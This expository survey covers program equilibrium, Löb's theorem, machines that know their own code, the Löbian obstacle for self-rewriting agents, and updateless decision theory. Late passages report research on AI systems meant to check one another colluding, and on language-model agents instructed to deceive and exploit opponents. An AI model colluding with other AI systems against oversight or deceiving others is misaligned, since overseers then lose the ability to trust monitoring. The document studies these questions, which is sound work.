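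The library covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairings, including each program against itself. It proves the outcome of 69 pairings. For the other nine, it proves what the outcome would be if certain proofs fit within the length limit and if they don't.

Duclaux and colleagues describe an earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns (2026), which formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues and sets no limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* does limit proof length. It covers nine programs and all 45 of their pairings, and an AI system re-proved 40 of the 45 results without help. This project and the bounded project by Duclaux and colleagues each describe themselves as the first of their kind.

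### Simulation with random stopping

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* avoids an endless regress by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has probability ε of stopping the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Computing one player's move takes (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations on average, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

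Because the program sometimes cooperates immediately, it is exploitable, unlike FairBot. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and gets 0 instead of 1, so its average payoff is 1 − ε. DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. With these payoffs, two copies of the program still form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2, because a player who switches to defection gets on average no more than the 2 that mutual cooperation brings. A smaller ε reduces the program's loss against defectors but makes the simulations longer.

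Oesterheld shows that ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, whether it cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's action. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Against CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, the required proof follows directly from the code.

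PrudentBot needs a small change, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects.

These proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length. The argument for FairBot has the form that the bounded version of Löb's theorem covers, so it should still work with a limit, but PrudentBot's second check could again be a problem. ε-grounded FairBot also saves no computation against a proof-based opponent, because simulating that opponent means running its whole proof search.

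Cooper and colleagues argue that simulation is more practical when the opponent is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what the network will do. Critch and colleagues dispute the general claim that simulation takes less computation. They argue that a proof search can be more efficient if it starts with statements that would cut short the players' reasoning about each other, as Löb's theorem does.

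Simulation also becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both other programs with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is 0.1, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of simulation to run, and each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it runs, so every chain of simulations ends. They prove that these programs can reach any payoffs the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than its threat point. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

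## Knowing one's own code and knowing that one's reasoning is sound

An agent can have access to its own source code in four senses. The table illustrates them with modal UDT in Newcomb's problem, where the agent uses PA as its proof system and considers one-boxing first.

| What the agent has | Does modal UDT have it? |
|---|---|
| It contains a copy of its code. | Yes, by quining. |
| It knows that the copy describes itself. | Yes. PA proves that the agent does whatever the code does. |
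| It can deduce its own behavior. | In part. PA proves what one-boxing would bring, but not that the agent one-boxes. |
| It knows that whatever it proves is true. | No. |

A program could store its own source code in a file without being able to establish that the file describes the program reading it. Logicians have mainly studied whether a machine can know both which code is its own and that its reasoning is sound.

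### Why no machine can know both

Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1951 lecture. Aldini, Fano and Graziani, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, quote his view that a finite rule might produce all the mathematics that people can recognize as true. If so, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct. In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf considered the possibility that a person is a Turing machine, an idealized computer, but can't find out which one.

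William Reinhardt later proved a formal result of this kind. An idealized machine can't know both its own code and its own *factivity*, the property that everything it knows is true. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof. It treats a machine simply as a collection of known statements that some program can list one after another. Kφ means that the machine knows φ, and Wₑ is the set of statements that program number e lists. The premises are:

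| Premise | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The machine knows basic logic and arithmetic. | Kφ, if φ is a tautology or an axiom of PA |
| It can draw conclusions. | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) |
| It knows that it has these abilities. | K applied to each premise above |
| It is factive. | Kφ → φ |
| It knows that it is factive. | K(Kφ → φ) |
| It knows that its code is e. | K(Kφ ↔ φ ∈ Wₑ) |

They lead to a contradiction:

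1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to "program e never lists φ".
2. Program e lists exactly what the machine knows, so φ is true if and only if the machine doesn't know φ.
3. Suppose φ is false. Then the machine knows φ, and since the machine is factive, φ is true. So φ can't be false, and it must be true.
4. The machine knows every premise used in lines 1 to 3 and can follow the argument, so it knows φ.
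5. By line 2, φ is therefore false, which contradicts line 3.

The argument uses the machine's knowledge of its own factivity only at line 4. Without that knowledge, the argument ends at line 3, with a true sentence that the machine doesn't know. An observer who knows that the machine is factive can work out that φ is true, but the machine can't.

Alexander points out that Reinhardt assumed knowledge of factivity without listing it as a separate premise. This makes it easy to overstate the theorem as "a machine cannot know its own code".

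### Machines that know one or the other

A machine that knows its own factivity is fairly easy to construct. Alexander starts with the basic axioms of knowledge, including factivity (Kφ → φ), and lets the machine know exactly what follows from them. A program can list these consequences, so the machine has a code, but it doesn't know which code it has.

Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that such a machine can also know that it has *some* code. The difference between this and Reinhardt's impossible machine is the position of one K. For a property φ(x) of numbers, such as "program x runs forever", the two claims are:

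- *Reinhardt's schema:* ∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ). There is a particular program that the machine knows to be its own.
- *Carlson's schema:* K∃e ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ). The machine knows that there is such a program.

Here Wₑ is the set of numbers that program e lists. Carlson's proof relies on deep results about infinite ordinal numbers. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty to the requirement that the machine know its own truthfulness globally. A machine that knows its own code is much easier to build without that requirement.

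*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a list of axioms, Σ(n), for each number n. The list includes logic, PA, the machine's ability to draw conclusions, the principle that the machine knows what it knows, and an axiom stating that the machine's code is n. Σ(n) also states that the machine knows each of these axioms, but it leaves out factivity.

A program can list everything that follows from Σ(n), and a fixed procedure computes that program's number, f(n), from n. For most n, programs n and f(n) list different things, so a machine that knew the consequences of Σ(n) would be wrong about its code. But Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some n the two programs list the same things. Alexander's machine knows the consequences of Σ(n) for such an n, so its belief about its code is correct.

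The machine is also factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, because its other axioms hold too and whatever follows from true axioms is true. Factivity isn't one of the axioms. If it were, this argument would be circular, because showing that the axioms are true would require first showing that the machine is factive.

Aldini and colleagues found that a machine of this kind can know its factivity in at least one case. Let φ(x) be the statement that program x lists its own number, and let e be the program that lists the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x). Then φ(e) states that program e lists e, which happens if and only if the machine knows φ(e). The machine knows this equivalence, so it knows Kφ(e) → φ(e).

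They summarize the result as "If I know which universal TM I am, then I know my factivity". This overstates the result, which covers a single statement. The abstract of their later *Theory of Knowing Machines* more carefully limits the claim to "(at least) a specific case". The case is also less surprising than it looks. φ(e) is equivalent to Kφ(e), just as "H returns 1" is equivalent to its own provability for program H. Alexander's machine meets the conditions for Löb's theorem, so it already knows φ(e), the only statement to which its trust in itself extends.

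### What modal decision theory gives up

These logicians weren't writing about decision theory, but we can apply their result to modal UDT by reading □ as K. The code in the theorem is the program that lists what the machine knows. For modal UDT, this is a program that lists the theorems of PA. The definition of □ in PA contains this program's description, so modal UDT knows the code of its own reasoning exactly. PA is also factive, but it doesn't prove □φ → φ in general, so modal UDT, like Alexander's machine, knows its code but not its factivity.

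The obvious way to give the agent both is to add the axiom □φ → φ to PA for every φ, where □ now means provability in the strengthened system itself. Löb's theorem applies to that system too, so the system would prove every φ, including ⊥. Each of the agent's checks would succeed, as at depth 0 in the depth table. The agent would always take the first action on its list, because the inconsistent system would prove that this action leads to the best outcome. If it considered the $5 bill before the $10 bill, it would take the $5. A FairBot that used the strengthened system would cooperate with DefectBot.

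Adding □φ → φ to PA is safe if □ still refers to provability in PA. In the new system, φ then follows from its provability in PA, but not in general from its provability in the new system. PA+1 adds only the case where φ is ⊥.

People who analyze modal agents can therefore use a premise that the agents lack, which is that PA proves only truths. The arguments that modal UDT never finds a false proof in Newcomb's problem and that the chicken rule never has to be applied both rely on this premise, so the agent can't use either one. This doesn't affect its choice in Newcomb's problem, but it matters when an agent has to rely on conclusions that it hasn't reached yet.

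### Relying on a later self

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that can rewrite itself. The agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. Another part of its program, which the agent doesn't fully trust, can suggest an alternative and a proof that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the alternative if the proof is valid.

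Now suppose that the suggestion is to become a successor with the same design. Assume the agent can already prove that this would be good enough if the successor always took its own fallback action. The agent then needs to prove that the successor will do at least as well as that. The natural argument is:

1. The successor will take its fallback action unless it has a proof that another action is at least as good.
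2. If it has such a proof, the other action really is at least as good.
3. Either way, the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.

Line 2 assumes that what the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove this assumption for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is at least as good as the fallback. Proving it for every action would mean proving that no action is worse than the fallback.

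Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't use the argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it proves that the change is useful. Its fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine could approve any policy, including the best one by accident, so the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing as it is.

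Letting the agent trust its later self can also be a mistake. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed at some point but doesn't care when. If it doesn't press the button now, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

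An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents some bad decisions as well as some good ones, and a repair has to allow safe rewrites without permitting endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic attempt to avoid the obstacle had almost the same procrastination problem.

### Successors with different axioms

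The simplest repair is to let the successor use weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another this way. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor.

Alexander found a similar arrangement for groups of knowing machines. They can all know one another's exact codes if each machine knows the factivity only of machines below it, in an order with no infinite descending chain. If the order has an infinite descending chain, such machines can't exist if they must also know some basic facts about computable ordinals.

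Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each system can trust the next, so an agent can keep approving rewrites. This doesn't conflict with Alexander's result, because the trust covers only statements that something holds at every step, where a program can check each step, such as "for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". To use this sequence, Fallenstein and Soares make the environment computable and replace the agent's overall expected utility with a sum over time in which later steps count for less.

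Other proposals change what the agent may do or what it has to prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a predicate for statements that an agent may assert. It also considers letting a second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean forbidding changes to some parts of its code. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that the agent prove only that a proof of safety will exist in the future. The agent then doesn't need the step from "provable" to "true", but anyone who wants to conclude that the successor will be safe still has to take that step from outside.

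### Logics without self-checking

Philosophers and computer scientists often model an agent's knowledge with logics that include the axiom Kφ → φ. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the most common of these logics fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Löb's proof carries over from provability to knowledge if such an agent knows every theorem of its logic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and has *positive introspection*, meaning that when it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

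The standard logics S4 and S5 meet these conditions and also have Kφ → φ as an axiom, so if the language contains self-referential sentences, the agent knows every φ. The usual logic of belief, KD45, fails too. It assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, though not that the agent's beliefs are true. Since this assumption is an axiom, the agent believes it, and Löb's theorem implies that the agent also believes a contradiction.

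Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. They keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. One of them adds that an agent believes φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. The other requires only that its knowledge doesn't rule this out.

This repair removes an ability that a proof-searching program has, since PA satisfies the matching principle □φ → □□φ.

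The repair also isn't enough for knowledge. The proof that a machine can't know both its code and its factivity doesn't use positive introspection, and a similar argument works here. Let φ be equivalent to "I don't know φ". If the agent knew φ, then φ would be true and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know φ, and φ is true. But this proves φ within the logic, so the agent knows φ, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the new axioms, but this contradiction doesn't require Löb's theorem. It arises in both new logics if their language can express φ. Their rules for belief avoid this particular argument because they don't require beliefs to be true.

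### Trust without proof

An agent might avoid the Löbian obstacle by relying on revisable estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses hypothetical algorithms that estimate mathematical quantities from informal arguments. If such an algorithm trusted itself, it would raise its estimate of a quantity when given an argument that a good argument for the quantity being large exists, even if it hadn't seen that second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but as of 2022 nobody had built an algorithm that has this property and meets the other requirements.

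*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility. One version of an agent trusts another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no reason to change them in its later selves. The paper sketches three theorems about updateless decision theory.

The first theorem covers UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy at the start. The agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, as long as the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later self. The same is true of modal UDT when its actions are complete policies, but it then has to work out its response to every situation in advance.

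UDT 1.0 chooses a response to each observation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent is told which attempt it is on and expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. The second theorem assumes that this problem does not arise. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

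In the third theorem, the agent knows that its later self will choose by maximizing expected utility, but not what it will choose. Demski and colleagues consider this essential, since an agent that could predict all its later decisions wouldn't need to make them later. The theorem has strong assumptions, however:

- Each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and can't lead to further modifications.
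- Modifying a response is worth exactly as much as already having the new response.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it could identify now.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and they don't yet have a realistic account of how an agent with limited computing power could form them. Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, but their proof still largely assumes the agent's confidence in its later choices.

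## Agents that cannot read their own code

Modal UDT can't prove that its own proofs are sound, but it has an exact copy of its own code. Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory (UDT), later listed this assumption among the theory's unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). Dai points out that UDT gives the agent its source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so whether its choice is correlated with another agent's is a well-defined mathematical question, such as whether PA proves that two programs always return the same value. Humans don't have their own source code as a string, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about these correlations.

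The objection limits where the theorems about modal UDT apply, but does not refute them. Modal UDT's proofs start from a sentence of arithmetic stating that a particular program takes a particular action. Nobody knows how to translate a person's statement "I take one box" into such a sentence.

### What a person can infer about a predictor

A person facing Newcomb's problem can still look at the predictor's record. Under evidential decision theory, a record only slightly better than chance is enough to favor one-boxing. But the record doesn't show why the predictor is right. The predictor may simulate each person's reasoning, so that a different decision would have meant a different forecast. Or it may go by age and profession, and be right because most people in each group choose alike. In that case, someone who reasons their way to an unusual choice doesn't change the forecast, unless the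 rest of the group reasons the same way. UDT treats these cases differently, so a person using it has to know something about how the predictor works.

A commenter on Dai's post thinks that such rough knowledge is enough and that people use it all the time. For example, people urge each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did, although a single vote almost never matters. The commenter breaks the reasoning into three steps: identify the people who reason this way, imagine the world that would follow from each conclusion they might reach, and adopt the conclusion that leads to the best world. Knowing something about one's own origins and other people's makes it possible to detect correlations with some probability, and source code is a case where the evidence is unusually good.

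How accurate the knowledge must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *r*. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*r* and defecting has an expected payoff of 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating is better only if *r* is above 75%, a much higher threshold than in Newcomb's problem.

Hofstadter's experiment with twenty friends suggests that a shared background may not make people's choices match often enough. With his payoffs, cooperating required a match probability above 71%, but two of the friends picked at random made the same choice only 56% of the time. Independent players who each defected with probability 70%, the share of the friends who did, would have matched 58% of the time. The commenter could answer that the 56% figure includes everyone, even the friend who flipped a coin,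 while the argument covers only people who go through the three steps. But then the person has to know who those people are. The first step assumes this knowledge, and it is much of what Dai was asking about.

Another commenter distinguishes two grounds for cooperation, similarity and knowledge of each other's source code. The commenter expects cooperation based on similarity to be fragile, because a small difference in code or circumstances could break it. Two FairBots written in different languages don't need to be similar to cooperate, since each can prove what the other does. Dai hopes that agents using UDT would still be correlated enough to cooperate despite differences in their code. Otherwise, the claim that they cooperate would have little practical use. The commenter isn't sure this hope is justified.

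Players who can't read each other's code can also be exploited by free riders. Dai describes a large population of UDT agents with a few CDT agents hidden among them, where all the agents meet in random pairs. With the same payoffs, if one player in ten is a CDT agent and the UDT agents cooperate, the UDT agents average 1.8 and the CDT agents average 2.8, so a CDT agent has no reason to become more like the UDT agents.

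### No copy, an unreadable copy and an unknown location

Unlike a person, a neural network has an exact copy in the form of a list of numbers, its weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why one network can't simply take another's weights as input. First, a network may have billions of weights, and a second network big enough to take them all in would itself be bigger, so the first would have to grow in turn to read the second. Second, weights describe behavior poorly. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the list but not what the network does, and two training runs from different random starts can produce similar behavior with very different weights.

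A network that tries to read itself faces the same difficulties, though its size is less of a problem than making sense of its weights. Quining shows that a program can hold its own full text, and a network could fetch its weights from storage a piece at a time.

An agent can still make some use of a copy of its code that it cannot read. In the simplest Newcomb problem, the proof that one-boxing yields the million depends only on the predictor running the same program as the agent, not on how that program chooses. A neural network could establish this by comparing its weights with the predictor's copy number by number and checking that both get the same input. This comparison fails if the predictor uses a retrained or compressed version, because the network would then have to prove that two different lists of weights lead to the same choice.

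An agent may also have readable code and a full description of the world without knowing where in that world it is. UDT handles this case well. *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives the example of an agent that wakes up not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and recommends that, until it finds out, it act as though it were all its copies at once. The driver who can't tell two intersections apart does much the same by choosing one policy for both.

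A drawback of UDT is that the agent's preferences must be about the world as a whole. Dai notes that UDT cannot express "indexical" values, which concern what happens to *me*, here and now, and that humans seem to have such values. For example, a person who cares only about the copy of themselves that wakes on Tuesday can't state that preference in UDT.

### Letting the choice settle the code

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed that an agent should treat its code as depending on its choices. Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that reads that its code is A, thinks it could take either action X or action Y, and takes X. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X in that situation. Because A's output in that situation is fixed, a world in which A returns Y instead is contradictory.

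Taylor's solution relies on the difference between a policy and a program. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every series of observations, and a program is one way of carrying it out. The same program can't carry out two different policies. If the robot's policy had been to take Y after reading "A", its code would have been different, perhaps B, and it would have read "B" instead. So when the robot compares policies, it doesn't hold its code fixed, even if it has already seen a printout of it.

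This approach suits an agent that has never seen its code, since it has no knowledge of its code to set aside. The approach also deals with spurious proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 bill has to rely on the facts that code A takes the $5 and that the agent runs A. If the agent supposes that it takes the $10, it also supposes that it doesn't run A, so the proof no longer applies. The agent can then work out what the $10 is worth without the chicken rule.

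In exchange, the agent gives up the ordinary assumption that its observations so far depend only on its actions so far, because the code it reads today depends on what it would do tomorrow. Imagining that its code is B rather than A also means imagining a different past, in which something led the programmers to write B. Usually many programs would fit the new policy, and the proposal doesn't specify which one to imagine. The smallest change would be to add a single exception to A, but Taylor concedes that a problem like Troll Bridge could punish agents whose code contains such exceptions.

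A commenter on the post raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid 10 while going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right in spite of this history. The most plausible world containing such code may be very different from the real one. If going right usually pays 100 in that world, the agent goes right.

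The commenter then imagines programs with built-in exceptions, where program N goes right whenever it has gone right on at most 1/N of its turns so far. If a tenth of these programs are in unusually rich worlds, the agent should find an attractive one by about N = 10. It would then never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, because it would keep imitating a program that was lucky enough to be in a richer world.

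Taylor replied that holding the code fixed is even stranger, since it means imagining that a perfect optimizer picks the worse option. An agent that goes right should conclude that it isn't a perfect optimizer. Taylor expects the approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, which also treats an act as a sign of the kind of agent that performs it. The commenter then found the idea more plausible but still expected it to run into the same problem.

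That expectation seems reasonable to me. The agent needs to know the payoff of going right in its own world, and Taylor's method may give it the payoff in a different one. Taylor doesn't present the method as finished, and claims only that it has better prospects than reasoning about contradictory worlds, which faces an obstacle in logic itself.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could also keep the description of its code but rely on probabilities instead of proofs. *Embedded Agency* calls doubt about what follows from one's own beliefs "logical uncertainty". An agent can be certain of an exact mathematical description of its universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from that description.

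Standard probability theory doesn't let an agent be uncertain about a theorem it hasn't yet proved. It gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls unrealistic. If "A() = 1" is a theorem, for example, it must have probability 1 from the start, however long the computation takes. *Embedded Agency* adds that no computable method can assign probabilities consistent with a sufficiently rich theory.

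Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns statements probabilities that improve over time. It works like a betting market in which every statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and efficiently computable trading programs buy and sell. The prices are set so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that a predictor matches the agent's choice in problem after problem, but PA has no proof that it always will. If the price of "the forecast matches" stayed too low, a simple trader could keep buying and profit without limit, so the price has to rise in the long run. Modal UDT can't use a regularity like this because it relies on proofs.

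*ARCHES* cites an advantage of logical induction: it doesn't treat the output of a deterministic computation as a random event, as earlier models of limited reasoners tended to. But the theory gives no upper bound on what such a reasoner can do and no practical estimate of how much computation it needs. It also supplies only part of what Dai says humans lack. A logical inductor assigns a probability to "A() = 1", where A is a fully specified program, so an agent still needs a description of itself to have beliefs about its own computation in this form.

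A theory based on rewards does not need to give the agent a description of its own code. Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, considers agents that face a series of decision problems, including bets on the digits of π and games against other agents. Hypotheses predict rewards for particular choices. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and turn out to be right.

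Suppose such an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that forecasts correctly. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and predicts a payoff of $1,001,000 fails when the agent tests it, because the agent gets $1,000. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts $1,000,000 turns out to be accurate. The agent can therefore learn to one-box without knowing anything about its own code or the predictor's. However, the guarantee is about an endless series of choices, so it doesn't help an agent that meets the predictor once. For games, Oesterheld proves a "folk theorem" about which strategies these agents can converge to. Folk theorems usually allow many outcomes, so they don't single out cooperation.

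Vanessa Kosoy also answered Dai with a learning theory. Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian" agents consider sets of possible environments and look for policies that guarantee a good result. In the comments on Dai's post, Kosoy suggests that people may have something like unconscious access to their code, in the form of an intuition about which minds count as "you". Alternatively, a future version of the theory might let an agent be uncertain about its code. Another version has a fixed boundary between agent and environment and needs no source code. Kosoy expects it to behave like UDT in Newcomb problems that an agent can learn about, but perhaps not when the agent would have to trade with worlds where it never existed.

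Like modal UDT, some of these agents start with the most optimistic hypotheses and lower their demands until something works. Dai said he hadn't studied the mathematics in detail and still considered most of the problems on his list "wide open".

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, introduced by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, remove the regress that arises when programs predict one another. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. For example, a program can ask it whether program M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below 1/2, but may answer at random if it is exactly 1/2.

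Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent, even though the corresponding equation in logic, p ↔ ¬p, has no solution.

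The counterpart of p ↔ p is a program that asks the same question and does what the oracle says. It can consistently return 1 always, never, or half the time. Unlike the fixed-point theorem for modalized formulas, reflective oracles don't guarantee a unique solution, so what an agent does can depend on which oracle it has.

With such an oracle, an agent can calculate exact probabilities in a world that contains itself and other agents like it. No computer can implement the oracle exactly. The agent must also name a program in each question, so it still needs its code. And the oracle doesn't determine which decision theory to use. CDT agents that consult one play a Nash equilibrium, so both defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

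### Partial knowledge of the other player

An agent that cannot read a program's code in full may still know something about it. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge. Each program receives a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program on a fixed list, and a "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. At one extreme, the belief identifies the opponent with certainty. At the other, it is the same for every opponent, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game.

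DupocBot, the FairBot with a proof budget, can be adapted to this setting. The new version goes through the programs that its opponent might be and searches, for each one, for a proof that the program would cooperate if it knew for certain which program it was facing. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, the *caution level*. Unlike DupocBot, the new version is exploitable, because its actual opponent may be a program for which it found no proof.

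Partial knowledge supports cooperation only if it reveals something about behavior. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, it can substitute a program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. For example, if the opponent can see only which company built a program, the player can replace a cooperator with a defector from the same company without changing the opponent's response. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria without randomization are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing a program's behavior has the same weakness if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

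They ran simulations with eight programs to see how much information is enough. Two always make the same move, four simulate their opponents, and two search for proofs. Each player scores 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other player −1. Beliefs about the opponent give more weight to programs that resemble the actual one, either in how they act against the eight programs or in how their code is written. The transparency level *t* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so *t* = 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

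The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution level α | Similarity of behavior | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With α = 0.8 and similarity of behavior, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 is mutual defection, but full cooperation becomes possible at *t* = 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Most of those below it ended in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled without settling, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time.

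The thresholds are specific to this list of eight programs, which both players know in full. They also rest on the assumption that a proof that another program's search fails is too long for the proof budget, which is an open question. If such a proof does fit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. There is also no theorem that more transparency always helps, since changing what programs observe can also change what they do.

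Cooperation can also be undesirable. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where cooperating would mean colluding. Their model weakens only a program's information about its opponent. The adapted DupocBot still refers to its own exact code in every proof it looks for, so the adaptation doesn't answer Dai's objection.

### Language models that read and write programs

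Language models can't interpret their own weights, but they can read and write ordinary code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it wasn't just recognizing labels such as "tit for tat". Models did worse on programs that use random numbers.

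In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a grid can take coins of their own color or hurt the other player by taking theirs. After each program had played ten rounds, the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs. This continued for ten generations, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times. Some agents had instructions only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where that would help.

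The programs could read their opponent's code while playing, and at first many did. Far fewer did after the first generation, as the agents responded instead to what they had already seen of their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved toward variants of tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. The agents instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't do much better than them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type would spread in a population. Pure payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

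This is weak evidence about cooperation through reading code. Tit for tat works because the players meet again, and it needs no access to the opponent's program, whereas FairBot can cooperate in a single round.

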